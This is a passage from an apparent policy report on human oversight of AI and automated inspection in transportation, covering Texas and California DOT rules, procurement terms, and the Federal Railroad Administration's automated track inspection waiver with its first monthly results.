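That last requirement is easier to meet for some outputs than for others. An engineer could search all 10,000 photographs in the earlier example in about 28 hours, or compile a crash digest by hand in 20 to 30. But nobody can calculate the forecasts of Iowa's neural network by hand. An engineer could make a separate forecast with a simpler method, but it would give a different number. The requirement is workable if the board means that the engineer must be able to reach a sound answer independently. If the board means the same answer, the requirement would rule out most machine-learning forecasts in work that an engineer seals.

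An engineer who could compile the digest by hand, but instead approves the AI's draft after 15 minutes, might meet the guideline on being able to reproduce an output and still miss an error.

Texas will soon have to apply these principles to road plans. TxDOT's plan for AI-drafted design documents includes "final engineering review and validation". If engineers saw the material only at that stage, they would not meet NSPE's definition of responsible charge, and they probably would not have "directly supervised" the work. They would have a stronger case if they chose the inputs, set the design constraints and reviewed intermediate versions.

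Engineering firms, which design many projects for DOTs, have received less strict advice. *Artificial Intelligence Guidelines* (2024), written for ACEC, an association of such firms, suggests that they "will likely want to include human editing", for example an independent review by the person in responsible charge. That person can be independent of the software but not of the design, so a firm that wants a check independent of both needs a second engineer.

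### Outputs that nobody has to seal

Many of the AI outputs described so far never reach a bridge inspector or a sealed plan.

| Task | Who must do or supervise it | Source of the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect a highway bridge | A qualified team leader at the bridge | Federal bridge rules |
| Calculate a bridge's safe load | A professional engineer | Federal bridge rules |
| Seal construction plans | The engineer in responsible charge | State licensing law |
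| List signs and guardrails | Usually whoever the agency assigns | Agency or state AI policy |
| Rank projects with a forecast | Usually whoever the agency assigns | Agency or state AI policy |
| Answer a question about a manual | Usually whoever asked | Agency or state AI policy |

The tasks in the lower half can still affect safety. If a forecast ranks the bridge over the creek too low, no engineer will prepare repair plans for it, so there will be no plans to seal. For these tasks, the requirement for human review comes mainly from rules on AI.

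### Approval depends on the state and the definition of AI

Egge and colleagues sorted the AI policies of the states and Washington, D.C., as they stood in November 2025. Seventeen states had no statewide policy and three had only non-binding guidance. Another 21, along with Washington, D.C., had binding policies that did not require prior approval. The remaining nine required approval for at least some uses.

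A crack detector would need different permissions in different states. Georgia's DOT would have to report it to the state's technology authority and get approval before buying it. Georgia defines AI so broadly that the same could apply to an ordinary deterioration model. Tennessee's policy covers only generative AI, so it would not apply to the detector. Virginia requires four levels of approval before an agency deploys an AI system. Egge and colleagues warn that central approval can discourage small experiments.

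A state without a statewide AI policy may still have rules on its use. A 2025 Arkansas law requires public bodies to adopt AI policies and to leave final decisions to humans. Florida's DOT has its own policy, which requires staff to disclose their use of AI and check the output for mistakes.

California requires a risk assessment for generative AI. According to the California Department of Technology, both of Caltrans's platforms underwent it before deployment, including reviews of bias, equity and, where applicable, privacy. Such a review can show whether crash digests neglect poorer neighbourhoods or expose personal data, but it doesn't measure how many false claims engineers catch in them. Caltrans planned to finish its own responsible-AI policy by December 2026, more than a year after both platforms went into use.

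Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, signed in June 2025, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties for state agencies concern their treatment of the public. For example, an agency must tell people when they are dealing with an AI system and may not use AI to give citizens social scores. The act also created an advisory board on government AI, to which the governor appointed the chief information officer of the Texas Department of Transportation (TxDOT). None of these provisions specifies who should check a pavement forecast, so that decision falls largely to TxDOT.

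Federal policy is more specific, but it doesn't bind the states. In April 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21 on "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. It gave federal agencies a year to introduce minimum safeguards, including testing before use, an impact assessment, continued monitoring and human oversight. The U.S. Department of Transportation must follow the memorandum, so the safeguards would probably apply if its Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) used software to decide which bridges were unsafe. A state DOT could use the same software for the same purpose without these safeguards.

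None of these rules settles who is liable when an AI-assisted decision contributes to a crash. Egge and colleagues say the legal frameworks are still being developed, and advise agencies to consider carefully which consequential decisions they are comfortable using AI for.

### Texas's low-risk ratings

TxDOT has one of the more detailed AI governance systems, under the slogan "Human-Led, AI-Supported". A human professional remains responsible for every output, whether technical, financial or administrative. A workgroup that includes lawyers, internal auditors and IT staff assesses each project with an AI component.

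The workgroup bases its three-step method on the AI Risk Management Framework, voluntary guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Staff first "map" a tool's possible problems, such as fabrication or a privacy breach. They then "measure" each problem by scoring its likelihood and impact. Finally, they "manage" the risks by reducing them or referring the project to a review board. As TxDOT describes it, the "measure" step is a judgment by the workgroup and need not involve testing the tool.

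The workgroup's low-risk ratings for more than 30 tools rely mainly on human review, so their accuracy depends on how many mistakes reviewers catch. Suppose a tool produces 1,000 drafts a year and 50 contain a serious mistake. If reviewers catch 90% of those 50, five get through. If they catch 40%, about the share of omitted flaws that trainees noticed in Bertović's weld experiment, 30 get through. The tool would get the same rating in both cases if assessors assumed that the review works.

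TxDOT has not published the individual scores, so it is unclear how many tools would have been low risk without review. It also has not published how many mistakes its reviewers catch. The ratings may all be right, but the published evidence is not enough to confirm them.

The agency can reasonably argue in its defence that most of its working tools are office software, where a mistake wastes money or time but is unlikely to hurt anyone. Measuring the review of every meeting summary would probably cost more than the mistakes do. High-risk projects are also supposed to go to a review board, and there may not have been any yet.

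That defence doesn't cover everything the workgroup assessed, because the workgroup's categories included engineering and traffic. It will also weaken as TxDOT finishes its tools for cost estimates and design documents. A low rating for those tools should depend on evidence that reviewers catch serious mistakes.

TxDOT's sample system for choosing projects can favor a tool that makes safety-critical decisions on its own. The system scores each proposal from 1 to 5 on data, sponsorship, feasibility, risk and impact, then adds the scores. Such a tool gets 1 for risk, but if it gets 5 for everything else, its total is 21 out of 25, which makes it a "Quick Win", a high priority for immediate implementation. The workgroup should stop such a project, but the scoring would be safer if a 1 for risk automatically sent the proposal to a review board.

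TxDOT already asks on its project proposal form who will verify the AI's outputs and how the agency will judge success after six months. The form's example of success is 90% accuracy in categorizing photographs, which measures only the software. TxDOT could also ask how much time the reviewer will have and what share of mistakes planted as a test the reviewer catches. It could then record each tool's risk with and without review, and treat the lower rating as provisional until it has the results of that test.

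### Why the contract matters for safety

Egge and colleagues expect most state agencies to buy AI instead of building it, and they call procurement a critical form of governance. The vendor chooses the training images, sets the default threshold and decides when to update the model, but the agency is still responsible for the result. FHWA holds a state responsible for bridge inspections even if it delegates them to a city, and an engineer can't pass responsibility for sealed plans to a software company.

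In a position statement, the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE, 2023) argued that those who design, develop or oversee AI with a direct impact on public safety should meet the same standards as licensed engineers. This is a policy proposal, not a law. In the meantime, an agency can use its contracts to get the information its inspectors and engineers need. Four contract terms matter most for a product such as a crack detector.

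| Contract term | What the agency could require | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Test data | A test on the agency's own images of confirmed damage, which the vendor has not seen | The agency relies on scores from other roads |
| Error reporting | Prompt notice of serious misses that any customer finds | The agency repeats another state's mistake |
| Notice of model changes | Warning before an update, and time to repeat the test | The detection rate falls without anyone noticing |
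| Audit rights | Access to logs, version numbers and a description of the training data | The agency can't trace the cause of a miss |

Suppose a detector finds 95 of an agency's 100 test cracks in January, but only 80 after an update in March. If the agency knows about the update, it can rerun the test and keep the old version, but if it doesn't find out until September, it has six months of inspections to reconsider. A version number on every result would let staff recheck only the photographs that the new version processed, when they might otherwise have to recheck them all.

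Some engineers can't meet their professional duties without such terms. Under North Carolina's guidelines, they should record data inputs, processing methods and validation, and make sure the data isn't changed without their knowledge. They can't do that if the vendor keeps its processing methods secret. In Kentucky, the state has to evaluate an AI product's fairness, privacy and security, and Egge and colleagues advise its transportation agency to work with the vendor to prepare answers for that evaluation.

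Agencies also need to settle who owns the data. Georgia requires contracts with AI providers to specify this, including for data the system creates. An agency should make sure it keeps its reviewers' corrections, because they show which mistakes the detector tends to repeat. They would also help the agency test a competitor's product, which might otherwise be hard to switch to.

A state DOT has a good chance of negotiating these terms with a small company that sells road inspections, since the state may be one of its largest customers. It has much less influence over a company like Microsoft, whose office assistant millions of people use on standard terms. If a vendor won't give notice of changes or allow testing, the agency can still buy the product for emails and meeting notes but not use it for engineering decisions.

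## Replacing some human inspections on evidence: the railway track case

Highway agencies have little experience replacing safety inspectors with machines, because federal rules require a person to be at the bridge for nearly every inspection, but railroads have more. On December 5, 2025, the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates railroad safety, let railroads drop one of the two weekly visual inspections it requires on most main lines if they measure the track by machine at least once a month.

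Before allowing this, FRA needed assurance, which means evidence and argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use under stated conditions. To be testable, the claim must be more specific than "automated inspection is safe", for example that a line with one visual inspection a week and a monthly machine run stays as safe as it was with two visual inspections a week. FRA published its conditions and reasons, and the first results are now available.

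### What the machine measures

Track geometry is the position of the rails relative to each other and to where they should be. A track geometry measurement system measures the gauge (the distance between the rails), the difference in height between them, and any place where they bend or dip too sharply. BNSF, one of the largest freight railroads, fits its version under locomotives. It uses lasers to take measurements every foot at normal train speed, according to Vantuono, in *FRA Restores ATI Waivers. It's About Time!*

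Measuring from a train can reveal faults that appear only under a heavy load, as *Automated Track Inspections* from the Association of American Railroads (AAR), the industry's trade group, points out. A rotten tie, for example, may hold the rails in place until a loaded train pushes them apart.

The system can't detect a missing spike, a blocked drain or a tree on the line. It detects a washout only if the rails have already moved. It also can't inspect turnouts, where trains switch tracks, and AAR (2025) agrees that people inspect those best.

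This is automated measurement, not AI, because the software compares a distance with a legal limit. Railroads also use machine learning to analyze the data, and some have cameras that grade the condition of ties, but the waiver doesn't depend on either.

A highway agency that wanted AI to replace some inspections would have to answer the same questions: which defects found by inspectors the software can also detect, who will find the rest, and what will happen if the results get worse. It would also need more evidence than FRA did, because a crack detector can fail on concrete unlike its training images, while a laser measures track gauge about equally well in Texas and Montana.

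### Trials that could not settle the question

FRA set the current inspection schedule in 1971. In 2018 it began approving test programs in which the large freight railroads combined geometry measurements with fewer visual inspections. BNSF moved from its test program to a formal waiver in February 2021, but FRA refused Norfolk Southern a similar one in 2022 and ended the remaining programs.

A working group of FRA's advisory committee met 11 times to review the trial results. In October 2023, FRA told the group that the trials had demonstrated "potential safety benefits". The trials could show little more than that, because several railroads had never cut visual inspections below the legal minimum. The group could not agree on a recommendation, and its task closed in March 2024.

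BNSF had also asked to extend its waiver to another 4,717 miles of track, including its main line from Chicago to Seattle. FRA refused, BNSF sued, and a federal appeals court considered the case twice. Trains' *Federal court orders FRA to allow BNSF Railway to expand track inspection* reports that BNSF won. In its June 2024 opinion, by Judge Smith (2024), the court found FRA's reasons for the refusal arbitrary and capricious.

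In April 2025, AAR asked for a waiver for all its member railroads. FRA (2025) granted only part of the request but opened the waiver to every railroad, including commuter lines.

| | Ordinary rule | AAR's request | FRA's waiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual inspections on most main lines | Twice a week | Twice a month | Once a week |
| Machine measurement | Not required on most track | Monthly | Monthly |
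| Deadline for dealing with a geometry defect | Immediately | 72 hours | 24 hours |
| Deadline for a severe geometry defect | Immediately | 48 hours | Immediately |
| Grace period after exceeding a defect limit | Does not apply | Two months | None beyond the current week |

The inspection schedule matters most for defects that the machine can't detect. Suppose an inspector has a 50% chance of noticing a cracked joint between two rails on each visit. With two evenly spaced visits a week, the crack goes unnoticed for an average of about 5 days. FRA's compromise of one visit a week doubles that average to about 10 days, and AAR's proposal would have raised it to about 23. Whether the delay under FRA's compromise is acceptable depends on how quickly such cracks become dangerous.

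### What each condition is for

With the weekly visit, a person still looks for missing spikes and washouts. FRA chose once a week because it was the most common schedule in the test programs, and wants to see that schedule work widely before considering further cuts. The waiver leaves in place a separate federal rule that requires railroads to inspect switches on foot every month.

A qualified person must review all the machine's data. For example, the gauge reading can jump where one rail crosses another, and a reviewer can recognize this as a false alarm. Every reading outside the limits counts as a defect unless the reviewer finds it wrong, so a backlog of unreviewed data can't make the track look better. Someone must then measure each defect on site, which lets FRA see how many the railroad confirms.

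The railroad must "protect" each defect within 24 hours, for example by repairing it or slowing trains. This period starts when the reviewer validates the data, not when the train records it. FRA requires a prompt review but sets no deadline in hours, which leaves a gap similar to the one around "discovery" in the bridge rules.

To keep using the reduced schedule, a railroad must stay at or below 2.0 geometry defects and 0.1 multiclass defects per 100 miles tested. Both kinds of defect are defined by track class, which sets the maximum speed. For freight trains, the maximum is 60 mph on Class 4 track, 40 on Class 3 and 25 on Class 2. A fault on Class 4 track counts as a geometry defect if it would be legal at 40 mph but not at 60. If it would be legal only at 25 mph or less, it also counts as a multiclass defect, which is more serious.

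A railroad that exceeds either limit must return to the ordinary inspection schedule from the following Sunday until the rate falls again, so it can't keep the savings while it argues about what went wrong. AAR had wanted railroads to stay on the reduced schedule until they had missed the targets for two months in a row, but FRA thought this did too little to address the risk of derailment.

The 2.0 limit is lower than the rate that FRA's own geometry vehicles found nationally. They recorded 8,452 exceptions over 188,146 miles in the first 11 months of 2024, or about 4.5 per 100 miles (FRA, 2024). The two rates may not count exactly the same faults, and FRA may send its vehicles to worse track.

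Railroads must report their results every month, including every derailment on the lines involved, and FRA has promised to publish the reports with its own analysis. Railroads can't add or remove lines during the year, which stops them from dropping one that performs badly. FRA can also pause a railroad's waiver even if the railroad has met every condition, for instance after derailments caused by the track.

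The waiver expires in December 2030 unless FRA extends it. An expiry date makes the railroads present their evidence again, which they might otherwise never have to do. The Long Island Rail Road still operates under a 1974 waiver that has no end date.

### How the numbers could improve without better track

FRA's letter warns railroads not to manipulate the defect rate. A fault counts as a defect only if it is too severe for the posted speed, so a railroad could make many faults legal by lowering the limit from 60 mph to 40 just before the measuring train arrives. If it then restored the 60 mph limit without repairing anything, it would report a lower defect rate while trains ran over the same faults at full speed.

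FRA lets railroads lower speed limits on poor track because it doesn't want to discourage them from slowing trains there, but it forbids lifting those limits before the track is repaired. Railroads must produce repair records if asked. FRA may also run its own vehicles over the same track and compare results.

A railroad can also lower its defect rate without breaking any rule by testing more often. Suppose 1,000 miles of track develop 30 new defects a month, and crews repair each one after the machine first finds it. One run a month gives 3.0 defects per 100 miles tested, which is over the limit. Five runs a month find the same 30 defects over 5,000 miles, or 0.6 per 100 miles. The track is safer because defects go unnoticed for less time, but it is deteriorating just as fast.

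Vantuono reports that BNSF expects to increase its measurements from 400,000 miles a year to about 5 million. If its track developed defects at the same pace, that change alone would cut the number of defects per mile tested by 92%. A limit based on defects per mile of track would avoid this problem.

The choice of reporting groups also affects the result, because FRA applies the limits to each group's average. According to BMWED, the union that represents many track inspectors, Union Pacific divided about 2,198 miles of track into ten groups. In a group of 220 miles, a single multiclass defect in one monthly run gives a rate of 0.45, more than four times the limit. CSX put all of its 4,516 miles into one group, so it could have a very bad stretch of track and still average below the limit.

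Even an accurately reported defect rate doesn't measure the share of defects the machine finds, because a faulty laser that detected nothing would produce a defect rate of zero. FRA partly guards against this by setting technical standards for the equipment and requiring evidence that it was working on each run.

A more basic weakness of the fallback rule is that both limits cover only track geometry. The main risk of fewer visual inspections is that broken ties, loose fasteners and washouts will go unnoticed for longer. That might not raise either rate, so the railroad could stay on the reduced schedule. FRA would have to learn of the problem from the visual inspection reports or, at worst, from a derailment.

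### Objections from unions and legislators

BMWED bases much of its case on the claim that machines can detect only 26% of track defects and that people alone can detect the other 74%. These are probably percentages of the kinds of defect. TTD's *Transportation Labor Opposes Rail Industry's Dangerous Push to Weaken Track Inspections* (2025), a statement from a federation of transport unions, says that visual inspections cover 23 kinds. Twelve members of the U.S. Senate (2025) wrote that 17 kinds are unrelated to geometry, and 17 out of 23 is 74%. The percentage doesn't show how common or dangerous those defects are.

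The senators also objected to letting trains, some carrying passengers or toxic chemicals, run over known defects for up to 72 hours. FRA largely accepted this objection. House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee Democrats (2025) cited the National Transportation Safety Board's report on a 2021 Amtrak derailment that killed three people in Joplin, Montana. The board concluded that automated inspections should supplement physical inspections, not replace them.

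Another union, SMART-TD, pointed out to Lassen (2025, *FRA action opens door for increased automated track inspections*) that no rule stopped railroads from measuring their track more often without cutting visual inspections. The union thinks the real aim is to save on labor.

AAR replies that visual inspections put inspectors at risk of injury, both beside the track and in their vehicles at road crossings, and make trains wait while they work. The railroads also say that inspectors who spend less time looking for geometry faults can concentrate on the defects that machines miss.

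The earlier trials provide some evidence for that last claim. Reason Foundation's *Expanding automated track inspection can improve rail safety* (2025), a comment from a think tank that supported the waiver, cites an analysis by AAR's research subsidiary. Inspectors found 10,645 defects unrelated to geometry before the trials and 14,831 in 2021, while the trials were under way, an increase of 39%. They might have searched more effectively, or the track might have had more defects.

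The same analysis reports that derailments caused by main-line track fell from 11 a year to three. If each figure is a count from a single year, luck alone would produce a difference at least that large about 6% of the time. Two of the three derailments happened while inspectors were still visiting twice a week, and the other happened while testing was inactive. The fall is therefore encouraging evidence for measuring geometry more often, but it is little help in judging whether railroads can safely halve visual inspections.

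Some legislators want to stop automated inspections from replacing human ones. The proposed Secure Tracks Act would put twice-weekly visual inspections into law. *Amendment Offered by Ms. Titus of Nevada* (Titus, May 2026) would require both twice-weekly inspections and regular geometry runs on much of the network. It would also ban any waiver that reduces inspections unless the new method can detect every kind of defect covered by the rules.

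No geometry system could meet that standard, but it may be the wrong one for a partial replacement, since a person will still inspect the track every week. It is fairer to compare the whole old schedule with the whole new one. The old schedule could still be better, and the railroads have not yet shown that the new one is at least as good.

### Where 4.54 and 0.01 come from

Supporters of the waiver often cite BNSF's figures of 4.54 defects found per 100 miles by machine and 0.01 by eye. The Fifth Circuit (2023), the appeals court that heard BNSF's case, attributes the figures to "observation by BNSF" and refers simply to defects. The Hill's *Railroads will be allowed to reduce inspections and rely more on technology*, an Associated Press story, repeats the figures and specifies that BNSF meant geometry defects.

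Both numbers therefore seem to cover the same kind of defect, the kind the machine was built to find. They leave out nearly everything inspectors report. In April 2026, CSX's inspectors found 252 defects over 56,989 miles of visual inspection, or 0.44 per 100 miles, and none was a geometry defect.

The comparison may also depend on how often each method covers the track. Suppose 100 miles of track have four geometry defects, and both the machine and the inspectors find all four in a month. The machine makes one run, so its rate is 4.0 defects per 100 miles inspected. The inspectors cover the same track almost nine times, so their rate is 0.46. If BNSF calculated its rates this way, part of the 454-fold difference comes from the inspectors' extra trips. Inspectors also can't find a defect that a crew repaired after the machine found it.

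According to Trains, AAR has used a different ratio from BNSF's program: 200 geometry defects found by machine for each one found by eye. Even BMWED has agreed that machines find more defects than visual inspections do. How many more is still unsettled, and the railroads' reports under the new waiver suggest a much smaller advantage.

### The first monthly reports

Union Pacific began using the waiver on March 29, 2026, and BNSF followed on its southern lines a week later. CSX was due to start on July 1 and BNSF's northern lines on July 5. *Automated Track Inspection Goes National*, a summary by the Alliance for Innovation and Infrastructure, a think tank that favors the technology, confirms that CSX started in July and Norfolk Southern in August.

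Before starting, each railroad had to submit a month of inspection records. The next table uses BMWED's counts from those records and, for CSX, the April figures in BMWED's *CSX-T Moves Forward with ATI Waiver Implementation* (2026). The union opposes the waiver, but its counts also contain evidence in favor of it.

| Railroad | Geometry defects found by inspectors | Other defects found by inspectors | Defects found by machine |
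|---|---|---|---|
| BNSF | 156 | 6,986 | 719 |
| Union Pacific | 16 | 629 | 35 |
| CSX | 0 | 252 | 60 |

BNSF's inspectors found about ten times as many defects as its machines, a comparison BMWED emphasizes, but 98% of the defects the inspectors found were of kinds the machines don't check for. BNSF prefers to compare geometry defects alone, because its machines found 4.6 times as many of those as its inspectors did.

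The most awkward finding for the railroads is that BNSF's inspectors found at least 42 multiclass (severe) geometry defects, while its machines found 10. Severe defects may be easier to see, or may have developed between machine runs. Some may have been on crossovers, which the machines don't have to cover. Whatever the reason, the inspectors were adding to what the machines found, even in track geometry, where the machines are strongest.

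CSX's track could get much worse before the fallback rule applied. In April, its machines tested 26,730 miles, enough to cover the waiver lines about six times if all the testing was on them. At that mileage, the limit of 2.0 defects per 100 miles would allow 534 geometry defects, almost nine times the 60 that CSX found.

Inspectors checking the defects CSX's machines had reported could not find 33% of them. Some were probably false alarms, but others may have been faults that appear only under the weight of a train. An inspector with a hand gauge can't easily tell the difference, so field verification is a limited test of the machines' accuracy. CSX also declined to collect the optional data on whether the waiver leads to earlier detection, fewer injuries or more efficient operations. Its April figures predate the reduction in visual inspections, so they can't be used to measure its effect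 on safety.

Union Pacific's inspectors found 645 defects in the month before the waiver and about 610 in the first month under it, although the required number of visits had halved. This rough comparison suggests that inspectors still find most defects, as one would expect if defects stay in the track until someone notices them. It doesn't show how much longer the defects went unnoticed, or whether they had worsened by the time inspectors found them.

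BMWED's *AAR Told Congress to Follow the Data. We Did* (2026), a letter from the union's president, reports that three of Union Pacific's groups exceeded the multiclass limit in the first month. The groups are so small that one defect in each could have put them over the limit. Under the fallback rule, Union Pacific should still have returned to two inspections a week on those lines, but the letter doesn't say whether it did.

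The letter also reports more than 1,000 untested miles at BNSF and more than 100 at Union Pacific. These gaps matter more than the breaches, because a line on the reduced schedule that misses its monthly run has fewer visual inspections and no machine test to make up for them. The union's totals call for some caution, because the letter gives 454 machine-found defects in the first month, while the figures on the union's website add up to 247.

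Union Pacific reported three derailments on waiver lines in just over a month, and BNSF's first report included no derailment data. Union Pacific's count can't be interpreted without the causes and the usual number of derailments on those lines. Near Altoona, Pennsylvania, two trains derailed after Norfolk Southern's waiver began in August. The company told the Altoona Mirror (*Norfolk Southern*, 2026) that it had not reduced visual inspections in that region, so fewer inspections can't explain those accidents. For the same reason, a good safety record there would not support the waiver. FRA makes the same point in its letter about any railroad that keeps its old inspection schedule.

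Derailments may be too rare to show, even by 2030, whether fewer inspections increase the risk. Suppose the waiver lines normally have 10 track-caused derailments a year, and fewer inspections raise the average to 12. Even if the risk had not changed, about 30% of years would have 12 or more. Over five years, the expected total would rise from 50 to 60, but a total of 60 or more would still occur by chance about 9% of the time. FRA could learn more, and sooner, by comparing the severity of the tie, joint and fastener defects that inspectors report on waiver lines with the severity of those reported on similar lines that still have two inspections a week.

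### Pavement surveys, where machines already do the measuring

Highway agencies have accepted automated measurement of pavement with much less argument. Vans with lasers and cameras record roughness, ruts and cracks, and states report the results to the federal government. A federal regulation, 23 CFR 490.319, requires each state DOT to have a data quality management program that FHWA has approved. The requirement covers both manual and automated data collection, so the people who rate pavement by hand must be certified, and so must the equipment.

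The program has to cover calibration, checks before and during the survey, sampling and review of the data, and what the agency does about errors. For example, an agency could carefully measure a few short stretches of road and drive the van over each several times. If the van's readings differ too much from the reference measurements, or from one another, the agency can have the equipment repaired before the survey starts. It can also have people rate a sample of the finished images again. If the data don't meet the state's acceptance criteria, the agency can reject them and order a new survey, which serves the same purpose as the railroads' fallback rule.

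This tests the measurements more directly than the railroads' defect limits do, because the agency compares the van's results with a reference. A van that missed cracks would do badly on the reference stretches.

Agencies can also tolerate more error in a pavement survey than in a track inspection. Small random errors largely cancel out when a state calculates what share of its roads are in poor condition, and a wrong score usually leads only to a badly timed repair. On a railroad, one missed defect can derail a train. Approval of a state's pavement data program is therefore good evidence that its vans measure roads well enough for planning, but not that the same cameras could replace a safety inspection. A van that measures roughness accurately every year could still fail to record a guardrail damaged in a crash the day before.

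## Which decisions should a human make last?

Transportation agencies often promise that a person will make the final check on anything AI produces. The argument for that promise has four premises:

- Some infrastructure errors kill people, and nobody can undo them.
- Agencies don't know well enough how often AI makes such errors.
- A human check would catch enough of them.
- Someone must be answerable for the decision.

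All four premises are true of some decisions, such as whether to reopen a damaged bridge to traffic. For many other decisions, at least one premise is false, and the agency may do better with a different kind of check or with none.

### Errors that kill, and delays that kill

The derailment at Joplin, Montana, killed three people and injured 49, according to TTD. Repairing the track afterwards cannot undo that harm, whereas an agency can correct a road's wrong pavement score after the next survey.

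But disasters are rare. InTrans' *Bridge monitoring is immediate, autonomous and easily accessible* (2016) put bridge failures in the United States at about 50 a year, out of more than 600,000 bridges. Staff who have to check every AI output will spend most of their time on outputs that could never hurt anyone.

Waiting for a check can also lead to deaths. The California Department of Technology says Caltrans's safety investigations used to begin only after crashes had accumulated, partly because engineers spent so long collecting data. Suppose an agency uses AI to choose repairs for 100 dangerous junctions. The right repair prevents one serious crash per junction every ten years, but at five junctions the AI chooses a repair that does nothing. If the agency makes all the repairs immediately, it prevents 95 crashes over the next ten years. If it first spends three months on a review that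 catches all five mistakes, it prevents 97.5. If the review catches only two, it prevents 94.6, slightly fewer than with no review. The agency could avoid most of the crashes caused by the delay if it started on the obvious repairs during the review.

A strict rule can also prevent some inspections. Suppose an agency has 1,200 staff hours a year to look for damaged guardrails in road images. Checking every image from one survey takes all 1,200 hours, while checking only the images that software flags takes 100. If a person must check every image, the agency has time for only one survey a year, and damage goes undetected for six months on average. If staff check only flagged images, the agency can survey monthly, and the average falls to a month and a half, even if the software finds only half the damaged guardrails on each pass and its misses are independent. The software may never recognise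 some kinds of damage, so the agency should probably give up one or two of the monthly surveys and use the hours to check a sample of unflagged images.

### Error rates that nobody has measured

The railroads told FRA that measuring track by machine would reveal defects earlier, reduce injuries and make operations more efficient. FRA replied that it "needs data to confirm" those conclusions, although railroads have used the technology since the 1970s. BMWED complains that Union Pacific and BNSF gave FRA lists of faults without the underlying measurements, so outsiders could not check what the machines had missed. California's crash digests rely on much newer technology, and the state has published no error rate for them.

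Agencies rarely know their inspectors' error rates, and software is easier to test because it can process the same images again and again. Network Rail, which runs most of Britain's railway infrastructure, uses AI to find defects in photographs taken from trains. Its representative Martin Frobisher told a committee of the UK Parliament that this was "more efficient and more repeatable" than having someone walk the track. Software can also repeat a mistake, but once an agency has found it, the agency knows what its inspectors need to look for.

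Not knowing the error rate is therefore a reason to test the system, and the agency should reconsider the human check when it has the results. But it may never have enough results to judge the risk of rare, deadly errors. To be 95% confident that a system makes a fatal mistake in fewer than one in 10,000 decisions, an agency needs about 30,000 decisions without one, which would take a century at 300 decisions a year. Tests on known damage are much faster, but they cover only the kinds of failure that someone thought to include.

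### Whether the person can see the mistake

The claim that a human check would catch enough errors has the weakest support of the four. It is well supported when the reviewer can compare the AI's answer with the object it describes. Siemens workers who could see the highlighted part of a circuit board overruled 97% of the AI's errors. But the trainees who checked Bertović's weld report accepted more than half of the planted errors.

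Sometimes a human checker could not see an error even with unlimited time. Many concrete bridges depend on internal tensioned steel wires, which can corrode and snap without visible signs. Pirskawetz (2025) describes acoustic sensors as the only reliable and affordable way to detect these breaks as they happen, and counts about 1,200 bridges on Germany's federal trunk roads, built up to 1965, as potentially at risk. An engineer looking from the road could not confirm an alarm from these sensors.

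### Being answerable without checking everything

TxDOT's rule that a human professional remains responsible for every output makes practical sense. When a contractor disputes a specification or a family sues over a crash, someone has to explain the decision, and someone needs the authority to correct it.

However, a person can be accountable for a system without approving each of its outputs. A chief engineer can answer for the choice of a crack detector, its threshold and the number of staff who check its results. This may even be fairer than holding only the checkers accountable. Nine crash digests take 23 hours to check. If a Caltrans manager gave an engineer two hours to check them and a false claim got through, the manager would deserve more of the blame than the engineer who signed the digest.

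Every AI system needs a named person who is answerable for it, but that alone doesn't justify having someone check every output. The decision to check an output has to depend on how much harm an error could do and whether the check would catch it.

### Three views of what automation may replace

TxDOT and Caltrans say a human should validate every output. Under TxDOT's policy, AI should "augment—but never replace" its employees' judgment. Caltrans also wants to shorten its decision times by 15% by June 2028, which could leave its engineers less time for checks.

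The railroads believe that good measured performance should allow fewer human inspections. AAR called its waiver request "limited relief", conditional on meeting preset safety limits. It argued that railroads could achieve the same safety in a different way, with less risk to inspectors, who are most often injured by slips and falls. FRA accepts the principle but wants stricter conditions, and will review the first year's results before considering further reductions.

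The rail unions want automation added to the inspections people already make. TTD supports using the machines "on top of the existing level of visual inspections", and some of BMWED's members operate them. In October 2024, FRA proposed requiring railroads to run the machines a few times a year without reducing visual inspections. TTD says the unions supported that rule, while AAR opposed it as too onerous.

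| Who | What people should do | Whether human inspections may decrease |
|---|---|---|
| TxDOT and Caltrans | Validate every AI output | Their review rules don't address this |
| AAR | Inspect less often where machines measure the track | Yes, while the track stays within set limits |
| FRA | Inspect once a week instead of twice, under its conditions | Yes, in steps, if the data support it |
| TTD and BMWED | Keep inspecting twice a week | TTD says machines can't replace inspectors, while BMWED leaves room for later proof |

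Everyone in this dispute says machines should help people, which obscures the disagreement. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces New Temporary Waiver Program* (2025) said the technology would "complement visual track inspections", but the waiver lets railroads halve the required number of those inspections. According to the Altoona Mirror, Norfolk Southern still uses the machines only as a supplement around Altoona, as the unions want.

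The Texas and California rules apply to AI outputs, while the railroads and unions are arguing about inspections. An agency could have a person approve every output and still cut its inspections in half, because an inspection that never happens produces no output to approve. To protect its inspections, an agency therefore needs a separate rule about them.

The railroads and the unions also disagree about whether the machines can reveal the problems that inspectors find. AAR says they can do so indirectly, because bad ties, spikes and ballast (the stones under the track) typically show up as geometry faults too. TTD says inspectors notice problems before they become defects, and The Hill reports the union's view that several small faults can derail a train even when none of them would trigger the machine. The railroads' own records could help settle this. For each serious tie defect an inspector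 finds, a railroad could check whether the most recent machine run had recorded a geometry fault in the same place. AAR would be largely right if it had in 90 of 100 cases, but if it had in only ten, the inspectors would be finding dangers that the machines don't yet measure.

BMWED and FRA still disagree about whether railroads can reduce human inspections before there is evidence that doing so is safe. BMWED backs the proposed Secure Tracks Act, which it describes as protecting human inspections "unless and until safety equivalency is clearly demonstrated". So the union accepts in principle that evidence could justify replacing some inspections, but it wants the evidence first. FRA wants to collect that evidence while railroads inspect less, because data from a railroad that hasn't reduced its inspections can't show that reducing them is safe.

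FRA is only partly right about this. On lines that still have two visits a week, a railroad could record which defects inspectors find on the second visit that they did not find on the first, and how serious they are. Under the waiver, inspectors would not have found those defects until the following week. This trial couldn't show whether inspectors look harder when they visit less often, but it would measure much of the potential harm without exposing anyone to it. Norfolk Southern could run it around Altoona now.

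### Six criteria

The premises suggest six questions to ask about any decision.

| Criterion | Question for the agency | A person should decide last if |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | What is the worst that an error could plausibly cause? | Someone could die |
| Reversibility | Could the agency undo the decision before it does harm? | It could not |
| Visibility | Could a reviewer see the error? | Yes |
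| Time | Can a reviewer finish before the delay does more harm than the error? | Yes |
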